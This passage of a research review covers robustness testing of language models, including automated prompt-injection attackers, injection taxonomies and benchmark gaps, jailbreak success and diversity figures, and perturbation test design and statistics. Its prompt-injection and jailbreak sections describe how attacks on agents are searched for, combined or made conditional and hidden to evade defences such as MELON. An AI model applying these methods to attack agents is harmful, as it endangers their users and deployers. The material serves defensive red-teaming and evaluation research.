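Because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that is used to measure its coverage, its high coverage score could be circular. To reduce this risk, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successful attacks from the text alone, without telling it which attacker wrote them. For 73% of the successful attacks that AutoPI wrote from a named sub-technique, the label matched that sub-technique. The researchers also measured diversity with two sentence encoders, which don't use the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's attacks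 were about as diverse as PIMiner's according to one encoder and less diverse according to the other. On scenarios that the benchmark's own attack could not break, AutoPI's attacks were more diverse according to both.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. AutoPI's full search succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, using nine techniques from five of the six classes. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill succeeded in five each, and the benchmark's fixed attack in four. AutoDojo, which ran on 57 of the scenarios, also succeeded in four. The paper's abstract puts AutoPI's success rate at 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is only one or two scenarios. The coverage figures for Haiku are just as uncertain because they rest on so few successes.

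### Limits of the AutoPI tests

Damianakis and Psounis gave the attacker the user's task and allowed it hundreds of attempts. After each attempt, they showed it the agent's actions and whether the attack had succeeded. A real attacker would rarely have all these advantages, and each failed attempt would risk detection, so the researchers don't treat the success rates as estimates of real-world risk.

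In other ways, the test was narrower than a real attack. AutoPI used one sub-technique at a time, but the typical template in the 13 benchmarks combines three techniques from two classes. There are 8,646 pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 sets of three, so a full search over combinations would quickly become impractical.

In the Qwen test, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never appeared in a successful attack, but they aren't necessarily ineffective. AutoPI stops at the first success and tries most forms of obfuscation late, so it never reached some of the 54 in the scenarios that were easiest to break.

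The researchers also replayed attacks that had worked against Qwen, unchanged, against the same model with one of three added defences. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again, depending on the defence. The test was static, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might do much better. The defences also lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 points.

### Combinations missing from benchmarks

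A benchmark can include every attack property separately and still omit important combinations. Chang and colleagues described injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. For example, the injected text may be visible or hidden, its instruction may apply immediately or only under some condition, and its effect may end with the session or persist in the agent's memory.

They labelled nine benchmarks and checked which categories occurred together. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations of categories each, or 144 combinations in total. Together, the benchmarks left 19 of these (13.2%) untested.

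The gaps were mostly among the less common categories, such as hidden text and conditional instructions. Of the 36 combinations of two less common categories, 15 (41.7%) were untested, compared with 4 of the other 108 (3.7%).

Adding more items of the same kind wouldn't fill these gaps. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attacks, but all of them belong to four scenarios that fix the attacker's goal and intended effect. A covering array of six items can include every pairwise combination of nine properties with two possible values each, so covering every pair doesn't require a huge benchmark, although six items would be far too few to measure a success rate.

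To see whether untested combinations matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo scenarios and used GPT-5.6-Terra to write a variant of each. Every variant had a conditional instruction, stayed on the user's topic, and was designed to change the content of the agent's work without adding an action. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, but 7 of the 40 variants (17.5%) did. With MELON in place, 20% succeeded. CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data, reduced the success rate to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks.

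The contrast between 0% and 17.5% partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because the original attacks never succeeded against it, so the variants' success rate could only match or exceed 0%. They also changed three properties at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Still, the model's perfect score on the original scenarios didn't carry over to the variants.

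### Attackers that lose diversity

An automated attacker that learns from its successes tends to repeat them. Tava (2026) measured this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by training a Qwen2.5-14B attacker to jailbreak the smaller Phi-4-mini, which was also trained to resist. The attacker was rewarded only for successful jailbreaks. After each update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava used a sentence encoder to measure how much the attacks on each request differed.

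Tava divided the average distance by its value before training. A fall from 0.40 to 0.25, for example, would mean the attacker had kept 62.5% of its original diversity. In three runs, the attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63%, while their success rates against the original, untrained defender rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, in one case to 166% of its starting value, before falling. Tava chose when to stop training after seeing that diversity had fallen below the chosen threshold in all three runs, so the size of the final drop is less certain than its direction. The experiment concerns jailbreaks and fairly small models, but Damianakis and Psounis describe similar narrowing in attackers trained for prompt injection.

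Narrow attacks can also make poor training data for a defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added a trained attacker's attacks, which clustered around two templates, to a model's adversarial training. The success rate of an attack family that the model had not trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. This is a single result and a change of only five percentage points, but it agrees with the finding that training BERT on character edits did not protect it from TextFooler. Damianakis and Psounis have not trained a defender on AutoPI's output, so we don't know whether its wider coverage leads to better defences.

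High success doesn't always come with low diversity. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of jailbreak methods against 20 models. They measured each method's diversity as the average distance between its successful prompts, where 0 means the prompts are identical. The table shows some results for GPT-5.2.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 0.820 |
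| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 0.795 |
| JOOD | 65.0% | Below 0.001 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 0.599 |

Mousetrap and EvoSynth succeeded about equally often, but Mousetrap's prompts were far more alike. AutoDAN's prompts varied a good deal but hardly ever worked. A tester can't reliably infer a method's success rate from the diversity of its prompts, or the reverse, although two of the strongest methods, EvoSynth and X-Teaming, scored high on both.

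Some of the low diversity scores may mean very little. Rainbow Teaming, a method designed to produce varied attacks, scored below 0.001, but its success rate against GPT-5.2 was only 0.5%. If the test used all 200 requests in the dataset, only one prompt succeeded, so there was no other to compare it with. *OpenRT* also compares prompts for different harmful requests, so a difference in topic can look like a difference in method. Tava avoided this problem by comparing attacks on the same request.

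### Dependence on the taxonomy

Technique coverage depends on the taxonomy used to classify attacks. AutoPI's successful attacks on Qwen covered all six classes, 91% of techniques and 59% of sub-techniques. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill also covered all six classes, so AutoPI's advantage over them appears only at the finer levels.

Taxonomies also differ in which distinctions they draw between attacks. PIAtlas does not distinguish attacks by whether the injected text is visible to the user, while Chang and colleagues treat visibility as one of their nine dimensions. *ASPIRE* counts combinations of consequence, method and environment. An attacker could cover all of PIAtlas without hiding text from the user or storing an instruction in the agent's memory.

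Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic and acknowledge that other divisions are possible. To check for gaps, they examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found none that required a seventh class. They matched 779 to at least one of their classes and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or where the text appears.

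This is useful evidence that the taxonomy includes most published techniques, but it isn't an independent test. The researchers themselves decided which categories were in scope, and they excluded nearly half. Their rules also require a new class to appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, so a new kind of attack could succeed repeatedly before it affected anyone's coverage score.

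Any fixed set of attacks reflects someone's choice of what to include, whether or not the tester uses a taxonomy. A published taxonomy at least lets other people see that choice and compare attackers on the same terms. AutoPI can run with a different taxonomy, which would show whether its lead depends on PIAtlas, but Damianakis and Psounis have not yet tried this.

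## What a broader test battery would require

None of the suites described so far tests every attack family on every part of a model's input. The table compares the main ones with two general designs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method for writing tests of particular language skills. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents RobTest, a toolkit that scores a model on eight kinds of edit.

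| Suite or attack | Part edited | Families | Random or searched | Validity check | Budget | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | Item | Words | Searched | Similarity filters, people labelled samples | Up to 50 substitutes per word | BERT, smaller networks |
| Zéroe | Item | Characters | Random | None on its own texts | Three severity settings | RoBERTa |
| Charmer | Item | Characters | Searched | Limit on edits | 10 edits, 20 on news | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2, Vicuna |
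| AdvGLUE | Item | All four | Searched then stored, some human-written | At least four of five annotators agree | 15% of words in word-level attacks | Ten at launch |
| PromptRobust | Instruction | All four | Mostly searched | Five people judged 100 instructions | About 100 passes over the data | Six, including GPT-4 |
| Brittlebench | Question | Characters, dropped words, added text, rewording | No search | GPT-5 and three experts checked four edits | One answer per version | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.5 |
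| AutoPI | Material an agent reads | Injected instructions | Searched and adaptive | User's task stays fixed | Up to 529 attempts per scenario | Qwen3.6-35B, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| CheckList | Item, or a new text | All four | Random or handwritten | Test writer's judgement | Set by the user | Three commercial services, BERT, RoBERTa |
| RobTest | Item | All four | Both | People rated samples, small edits count more | At least 100 versions per item and edit size | Two sizes of RoBERTa |

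Only RobTest has both random and searched versions of the same edits, and only AutoPI diagnoses its failures and rewrites its attacks. Running all nine would repeat many of the same typos and synonym swaps while barely testing combinations of edits or languages other than English.

### Threat models

A threat model describes who might change the text, what they can change, what they know about the model and what they want.

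| | Customer support assistant | Filter for abusive comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who changes the text | Customers, by accident | People who want to post abuse |
| What they can change | Spelling and wording of a question | Anything in their own post |
| What they know | Nothing about the model | Whether each post got through |
| Attempts | One | 20 |
| Most useful score | Average over realistic edits | Share of posts blocked on every attempt |

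A published threat model lets other people check whether the tests fit it. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who is either an insider or someone who has broken into the server hosting a code-writing model. The attacker can change users' prompts, sees only the model's outputs and wants the model to write faulty or insecure code. But someone with this much control could ask for insecure code directly, so the typos and rewordings the paper tests seem to represent careless users better than this attacker.

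Chen and colleagues label each kind of edit by who is likely to make it. They assign synonyms, inflections and new sentence structures to ordinary users, distracting sentences to attackers, and typos, look-alike letters and phonetic spellings to both.

The tester also has to decide which errors matter. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call this "robustness of what", as opposed to "robustness to what". A video filter for children should rarely let a harmful video through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. In a system that detects shoplifters, false alarms may be acceptable if it catches most thieves. Accuracy under typos would count misses and false alarms equally.

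### Families and test types

A long list of edits doesn't guarantee broad coverage. IBM's *perturber* has 68 edits in 11 families, but one family is a control that leaves the text unchanged, and another rewrites JSON schemas, which specify the format of structured data. Its "word_level" family has 15 edits, but most change spelling, spacing or punctuation. Only a few change whole words, such as those that substitute synonyms or confusable words or drop function words.

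A grid with attack families as rows and parts of the input as columns makes gaps easier to find. For a multiple-choice test, the columns would be the instruction, the question and the answer options. A suite that edits only questions would leave two columns empty, even if it included many kinds of typo.

CheckList uses a similar grid. Its rows are skills such as vocabulary, negation and understanding the order of events, and its columns are three types of test:

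- A minimum functionality test uses simple new examples to check one skill.
- An invariance test changes a text in a way that should not affect the prediction.
- A directional expectation test changes a text in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

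Ribeiro and colleagues applied these tests to three commercial sentiment services and two research models. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
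| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The commercial services withstood about nine in ten typos but misclassified nearly every sentence like the one in the last row. These results are from 2019 and 2020, so they don't describe current services, but they show why perturbation tests aren't enough on their own. A model that labelled every text "positive" would pass every invariance test, as well as a directional test that requires only that the sentiment not become more positive. Minimum functionality tests with clearly negative examples would expose it.

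Invariance tests also compare a model's predictions only with each other, so they need no labelled data. But a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer before and after an edit. A battery that reports robust accuracy therefore needs labelled data.

### Random and searched versions of the same edit

RobTest applies each kind of edit in two ways. The rule-based version chooses which words to edit without using the model. The score-based version hides each word in turn, measures how far the model's confidence falls, and edits the words whose absence lowers it most. For each version, the toolkit reports the average share of edited texts that the model gets right and the share of items on which it gets every edited text right.

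In tests on RoBERTa, the score-based attacks lowered the average score more, but the rule-based attacks lowered the worst-case score more. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the score-based attacks change only the important words and so try fewer possibilities. With at least 100 edited versions of each item at each edit size, random editing is a fairly effective search.

A battery should therefore include both searched and random edits, with the same limits on edits and the same number of tries. If the searched edits break no more items than the random ones, the search may be too weak to reveal the worst case. The average score is also useful, because large edits pushed most worst-case scores too close to zero to distinguish between models.

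### Validity for each edit and size

Chen and colleagues asked three people to judge whether successful attacks kept the original label and the meaning that determines it. The table shows the share of texts that the majority accepted. For typos and look-alike letters, edit size is the share of characters changed; for synonyms and inflections, it is the share of words changed; and for distracting text, it is the distance between sentence embeddings.

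| Edit size | Typos | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Inflections | Distracting text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 96% | 100% | 44% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | 32% | 100% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 94% | 20% | 100% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 86% | 14% | 98% | 82% |

No single size limit would suit all five columns. Changing the inflection of half the words left almost every text valid, while typos in 30% of characters made about three-quarters of the texts invalid. Most synonym attacks were invalid even at the smallest size. Each figure comes from 50 texts, so figures near 50% have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

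RobTest deals with invalid texts by giving small edits more weight. If θ₁ to θₙ are a model's scores from the largest edits to the smallest, the toolkit starts with V₁ = θ₁ and then calculates

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

With β = 0.5 and scores of 20, 30, 50, 80 and 90, the successive values are 20, 25, 37.5, 58.8 and 74.4. The last value is the final score, and it is higher than the plain average of 54 because the score for the smallest edits gets half the weight.

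Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to give heavily edited texts more weight, but in the formula a smaller β gives them less. With β = 0.2, the smallest edits would receive 80% of the weight. A tester can avoid this problem by publishing the score and the share of valid texts for each edit size.

### Same meaning or same answer

The share of edited texts judged valid also depends on what the judge is asked to decide. *perturber* used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether each edited text meant the same as the original, and the model accepted 74% of the word-level pairs. Brittlebench used GPT-5 to judge whether an edited question still had the information needed to reach its answer, and 99.8% passed.

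These figures don't show that Brittlebench's edits were more careful, because *perturber*'s figures come from only six input texts, and the edits and judges also differed. The criteria can also give different results for the same edit. Putting "I'm writing a quiz." before "What is the capital of France?" adds information but doesn't change the answer.

For a test of accuracy on questions with fixed answers, an altered input only needs to keep the same correct answer. For translation and summarisation, it must keep the same meaning, because a good output depends on everything the input says. A battery that covers both kinds of task should record whether each altered input keeps the answer and whether it keeps the meaning.

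Automatic judges can also misjudge edits. *perturber*'s judge gave low scores to character edits that, according to the paper, readers can still understand. A language model used as a judge may fail on the same noise as the model being tested, so people need to check a sample of its scores.

That sample should include the texts on which the tested model failed. Suppose 2% of all edited texts are invalid and the model fails on 5% of the full set. If it fails on every invalid text, those texts account for 40% of its failures, even though 98% of the suite's texts are valid.

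### A design with 16 combinations

Testing every combination of edits quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a tester makes five choices, each with four options.

| Choice | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | None | Typos | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters |
| Words | None | Synonyms | Inflections | Dropped function words |
| Added text | None | Web address | Irrelevant sentence | Persona |
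| Rewording | None | Translation and back | New sentence structure | Free paraphrase |
| Layout | None | Quotation marks | Extra line breaks | Extra spaces |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. An orthogonal array, a covering array in which every pair of options occurs equally often, needs only 16 of them. Each code below gives the five options in order, so 01123 means no character edit, synonyms, a web address, a new sentence structure and extra spaces.

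| Tests 1–4 | Tests 5–8 | Tests 9–12 | Tests 13–16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00000 | 10111 | 20222 | 30333 |
| 01123 | 11032 | 21301 | 31210 |
| 02231 | 12320 | 22013 | 32102 |
| 03312 | 13203 | 23130 | 33021 |

Five choices with four options each form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of options, for a total of 160. Each test includes ten of these combinations, so 16 tests are just enough to include every combination once.

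The array includes every pair of options but may not include the worst case. If only one of the 1,024 combinations breaks the model, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the array has a 16/1,024 chance, or 1.6%, of including it. The array also includes only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three options.

Failures would also be hard to explain, because every test in this array except the unedited one applies four edits at once. For example, typos and synonyms occur together only in test 11032, which also has a free paraphrase and extra line breaks. If the model fails that test, the tester can't tell which edits were responsible. Four edits are also more likely than one to make the text invalid.

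Adding the 15 tests that each use a single edit would make the results easier to interpret and bring the total to 31. The tester must keep the order of the edits fixed, because paraphrasing may remove typing errors added before it.

### How well small sets find failures

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what such shortcuts miss. They applied five kinds of image edit and five kinds of text edit, each at four strengths, to 1,500 questions about pictures, which gave 400 combinations of image and text edits per question.

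Two Qwen models answered 540 and 658 questions correctly, both without edits and with each of 40 edits applied alone. The models failed 29% and 26% of these questions, respectively, under at least one combination of edits, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of all tests with combined edits. Chance explains few of the failures, since about 90% recurred on a rerun.

The researchers then compared ways to choose 25 combinations for each question. In their design, 25 was the fewest that could include every pair, because the five kinds of image edit and five kinds of text edit alone form 25 pairs.

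| How the 25 tests were chosen | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest edits first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that broke other models most | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice but missed more than two-fifths of the affected questions. Results from other models best predicted where a new model would fail. Even among questions that passed all 25 combinations of the strongest edits, 11% to 14% failed under some other combination. These results are for questions paired with pictures, so combinations of text edits alone may behave differently.

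Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, tested a RoBERTa model that judged whether two questions were paraphrases. They ran all 1,296 combinations of four types of edit (synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation changes), each at six levels including zero. They looked for the best trade-offs between harm to the model and similarity to the original text, meaning combinations that no other matched or beat on both. By one measure of similarity, 13 combinations qualified. Two used one type of edit, seven used two, two used three and two used all four, so testing each type alone would have missed 11 of the 13. The similarity scores were automatic, and nobody checked whether the edited questions kept their correct labels.

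Tests with one or two edits can sometimes predict how a model will handle more edits at once. If a model stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of items under three separate edits, and the edits act independently, it should withstand all three together on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of items. Edits often interact, as Brittlebench's damaging pairs suggest, so *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) trained a separate predictor on the results of tests with one or two edits. It estimated average accuracy under three or four edits with an error below 7% and cut the number of model runs by 60% to 80%. An average doesn't show which items fail, so this method is better for estimating typical performance than for finding worst cases.

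### Languages, tasks and a held-out family

A battery needs texts in every language that the model's users write, with edits suited to each script. It also needs separate texts for dialects. *perturber* can change American spellings to British ones, and RobTest changes word endings, but neither edit reproduces the vocabulary or grammar of a dialect. Speakers of each dialect would have to write or check its texts.

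The tester could make language one of the five choices in the 16-test array to avoid multiplying the number of tests. But each of four languages would then get only four tests, too few to show how robust the model is in any one of them. The same is true of tasks, so a language or task that matters to the user needs its own full set of tests.

The battery should also withhold at least one entire attack family from developers. New examples of a type of edit used in training would test only whether the training worked on that type. The ATINTER defence, for instance, was trained on TextFooler attacks and helped far more against them than against BAE attacks.

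When Wan and Wang kept three of the five image families and three of the five text families, the smaller set exposed about three-fifths of the affected Qwen questions on average. That share varied considerably with the families they kept, so testers should change the held-out family from time to time.

### Adaptive attacks and a stated budget

If people have reason to attack a system, its test battery needs an adaptive part, in which human or automated attackers design new attacks against the finished system, including its defences. The report should give technique coverage as well as the success rate, since one technique may account for most of the successes.

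The outcome of an attack depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) ran three attacks against BERT and four similar classifiers of film reviews.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Attack | 80–100% | 85–135 |
| Typos | 50–90% | 339–381 |
| Substitutions from a fixed list | 10–40% | About 2 |

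With a limit of 150 queries, many of the typo attacks would probably run out of queries before they succeeded. With a limit of five, the fixed list might be the most effective of the three, although it is the weakest in the table. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small sample or heavy rounding. The differences in query counts are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

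A useful report would give the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts instead of only at the end. It should also state the limit on edits, whether the attacker could see the model's confidence scores, and how much compute went into training the attacker beforehand.

### Results for each family and for all of them together

The tester should report a score for every family, along with robust accuracy over all of them. If the tester also publishes whether the model answered each item correctly under each edit, anyone can calculate robust accuracy for the families that matter to them.

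Item-level results also show changes that averages hide. In a preview of a larger study, *perturber* describes a test that swapped commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there". The swaps changed about fifty answers on every model tested, but average accuracy stayed almost the same on each because some answers became correct while others became wrong.

### How many items to test

For a proportion p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

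1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 items and a proportion near one half, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points either way. A margin of 3 points requires about 1,070 items, and a margin of 2 points about 2,400. Splitting 400 items equally among four languages raises the margin for each language to about 10 points.

The items have to be different texts. Twenty-five edited versions of each of 16 questions make 400 tests, but the versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide much less information than 400 separate questions.

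Testing the same items with and without an edit makes the comparison more precise. Suppose adding typos to 400 items makes 40 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points. With a different set of 400 items for each test, the margin would be about 7 points when accuracy is near one half.

The simple formula becomes unreliable when a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. *TestifAI* gives a minimum sample size of nine times the larger of p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, where p is the model's accuracy. The minimum is 171 items at 95% accuracy and 891 at 99%, so 400 items would be too few at 99%.

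Testing many edits also produces false alarms. If a tester compares 30 edited conditions with the unedited one and accepts any difference significant at the 5% level, an average of 1.5 will appear harmful or helpful by chance even if none has any effect. The tester can apply a stricter threshold or retest the apparent failures on new items.

More detailed statistics may also help. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between questions. It reports that in many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

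### Cost and contamination

With 400 items, the 31-test design requires 12,400 answers from each model for one task in one language. Testing all 1,024 combinations would require 409,600. Extending the 31-test design to three tasks in four languages would require 148,800 answers per model.

Searches and human checks can require more resources than the fixed tests. A search in each of the four families, with 100 queries for each of 400 items, takes 160,000 queries per task and language. Having three people judge 50 texts for each of the 30 edited conditions takes 4,500 judgements, or 54,000 across three tasks in four languages. A tester with limited resources might run the searches on fewer items and have people judge only the texts on which the model failed.

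Published test items can leak into a model's training data and raise its score. Random edits are a partial solution. *perturber*'s non-AI edits always produce the same text when given the same starting number, or seed, and a new seed can produce a different text. A tester can publish the editing program but keep the seeds and the original items private until the test is over. This prevents a model from memorising the exact texts but doesn't stop developers from training on the same kinds of edit, so the held-out family is also necessary.

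### When a small suite is enough

A small suite takes little compute and is easy to repeat, so it works well for regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. If a model's accuracy under a fixed set of synonym swaps falls from 80% to 65% after an update, the developer has a reason to investigate before running anything larger. The suite can be useful for this without representing every attack, but an unchanged score wouldn't show that robustness to typos or added sentences had stayed the same.

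Developers can choose the small set from earlier failures. In Wan and Wang's study, the ten combinations that ranked highest on other models' results found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, while the ten strongest combinations found about 30%. Collecting those results took hundreds of thousands of model calls, so the method makes most sense for developers who already have them.

*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) also looked for a small, efficient set of combined edits. Three edits stood out in its results. Two were word-level edits, one replacing words with similar ones and the other adding similar words, and the third changed the appearance of the text.

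### Official standards and guidance

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness but leaves the details to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues explain that Article 15, which sets this requirement, doesn't specify metrics or acceptable thresholds. When they wrote in November 2025, the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted was a general overview of assessment methods for neural networks. They propose separate standards for different uses, supported by a shared collection of tests that developers could update.

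More specific European standards are still in preparation. The *AI trustworthiness framework* listing from DIN, Germany's standards institute, gives January 2027 as the date for a draft on accuracy and robustness. DIN also lists a project on robustness alone, which began on 4 August 2026. CEN's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), entered its enquiry stage on 7 May 2026.

Recent guidance outside these standards concerns evaluation in general. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft voluntary practices for testing language models. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan.

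The network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, state what they leave out, choose enough items for adequate statistical power and consider contamination. It also recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. All of this applies to a robustness battery, but the document excludes adversarial probing for vulnerabilities. Evaluators must still choose their own attack families, budgets and passing scores.
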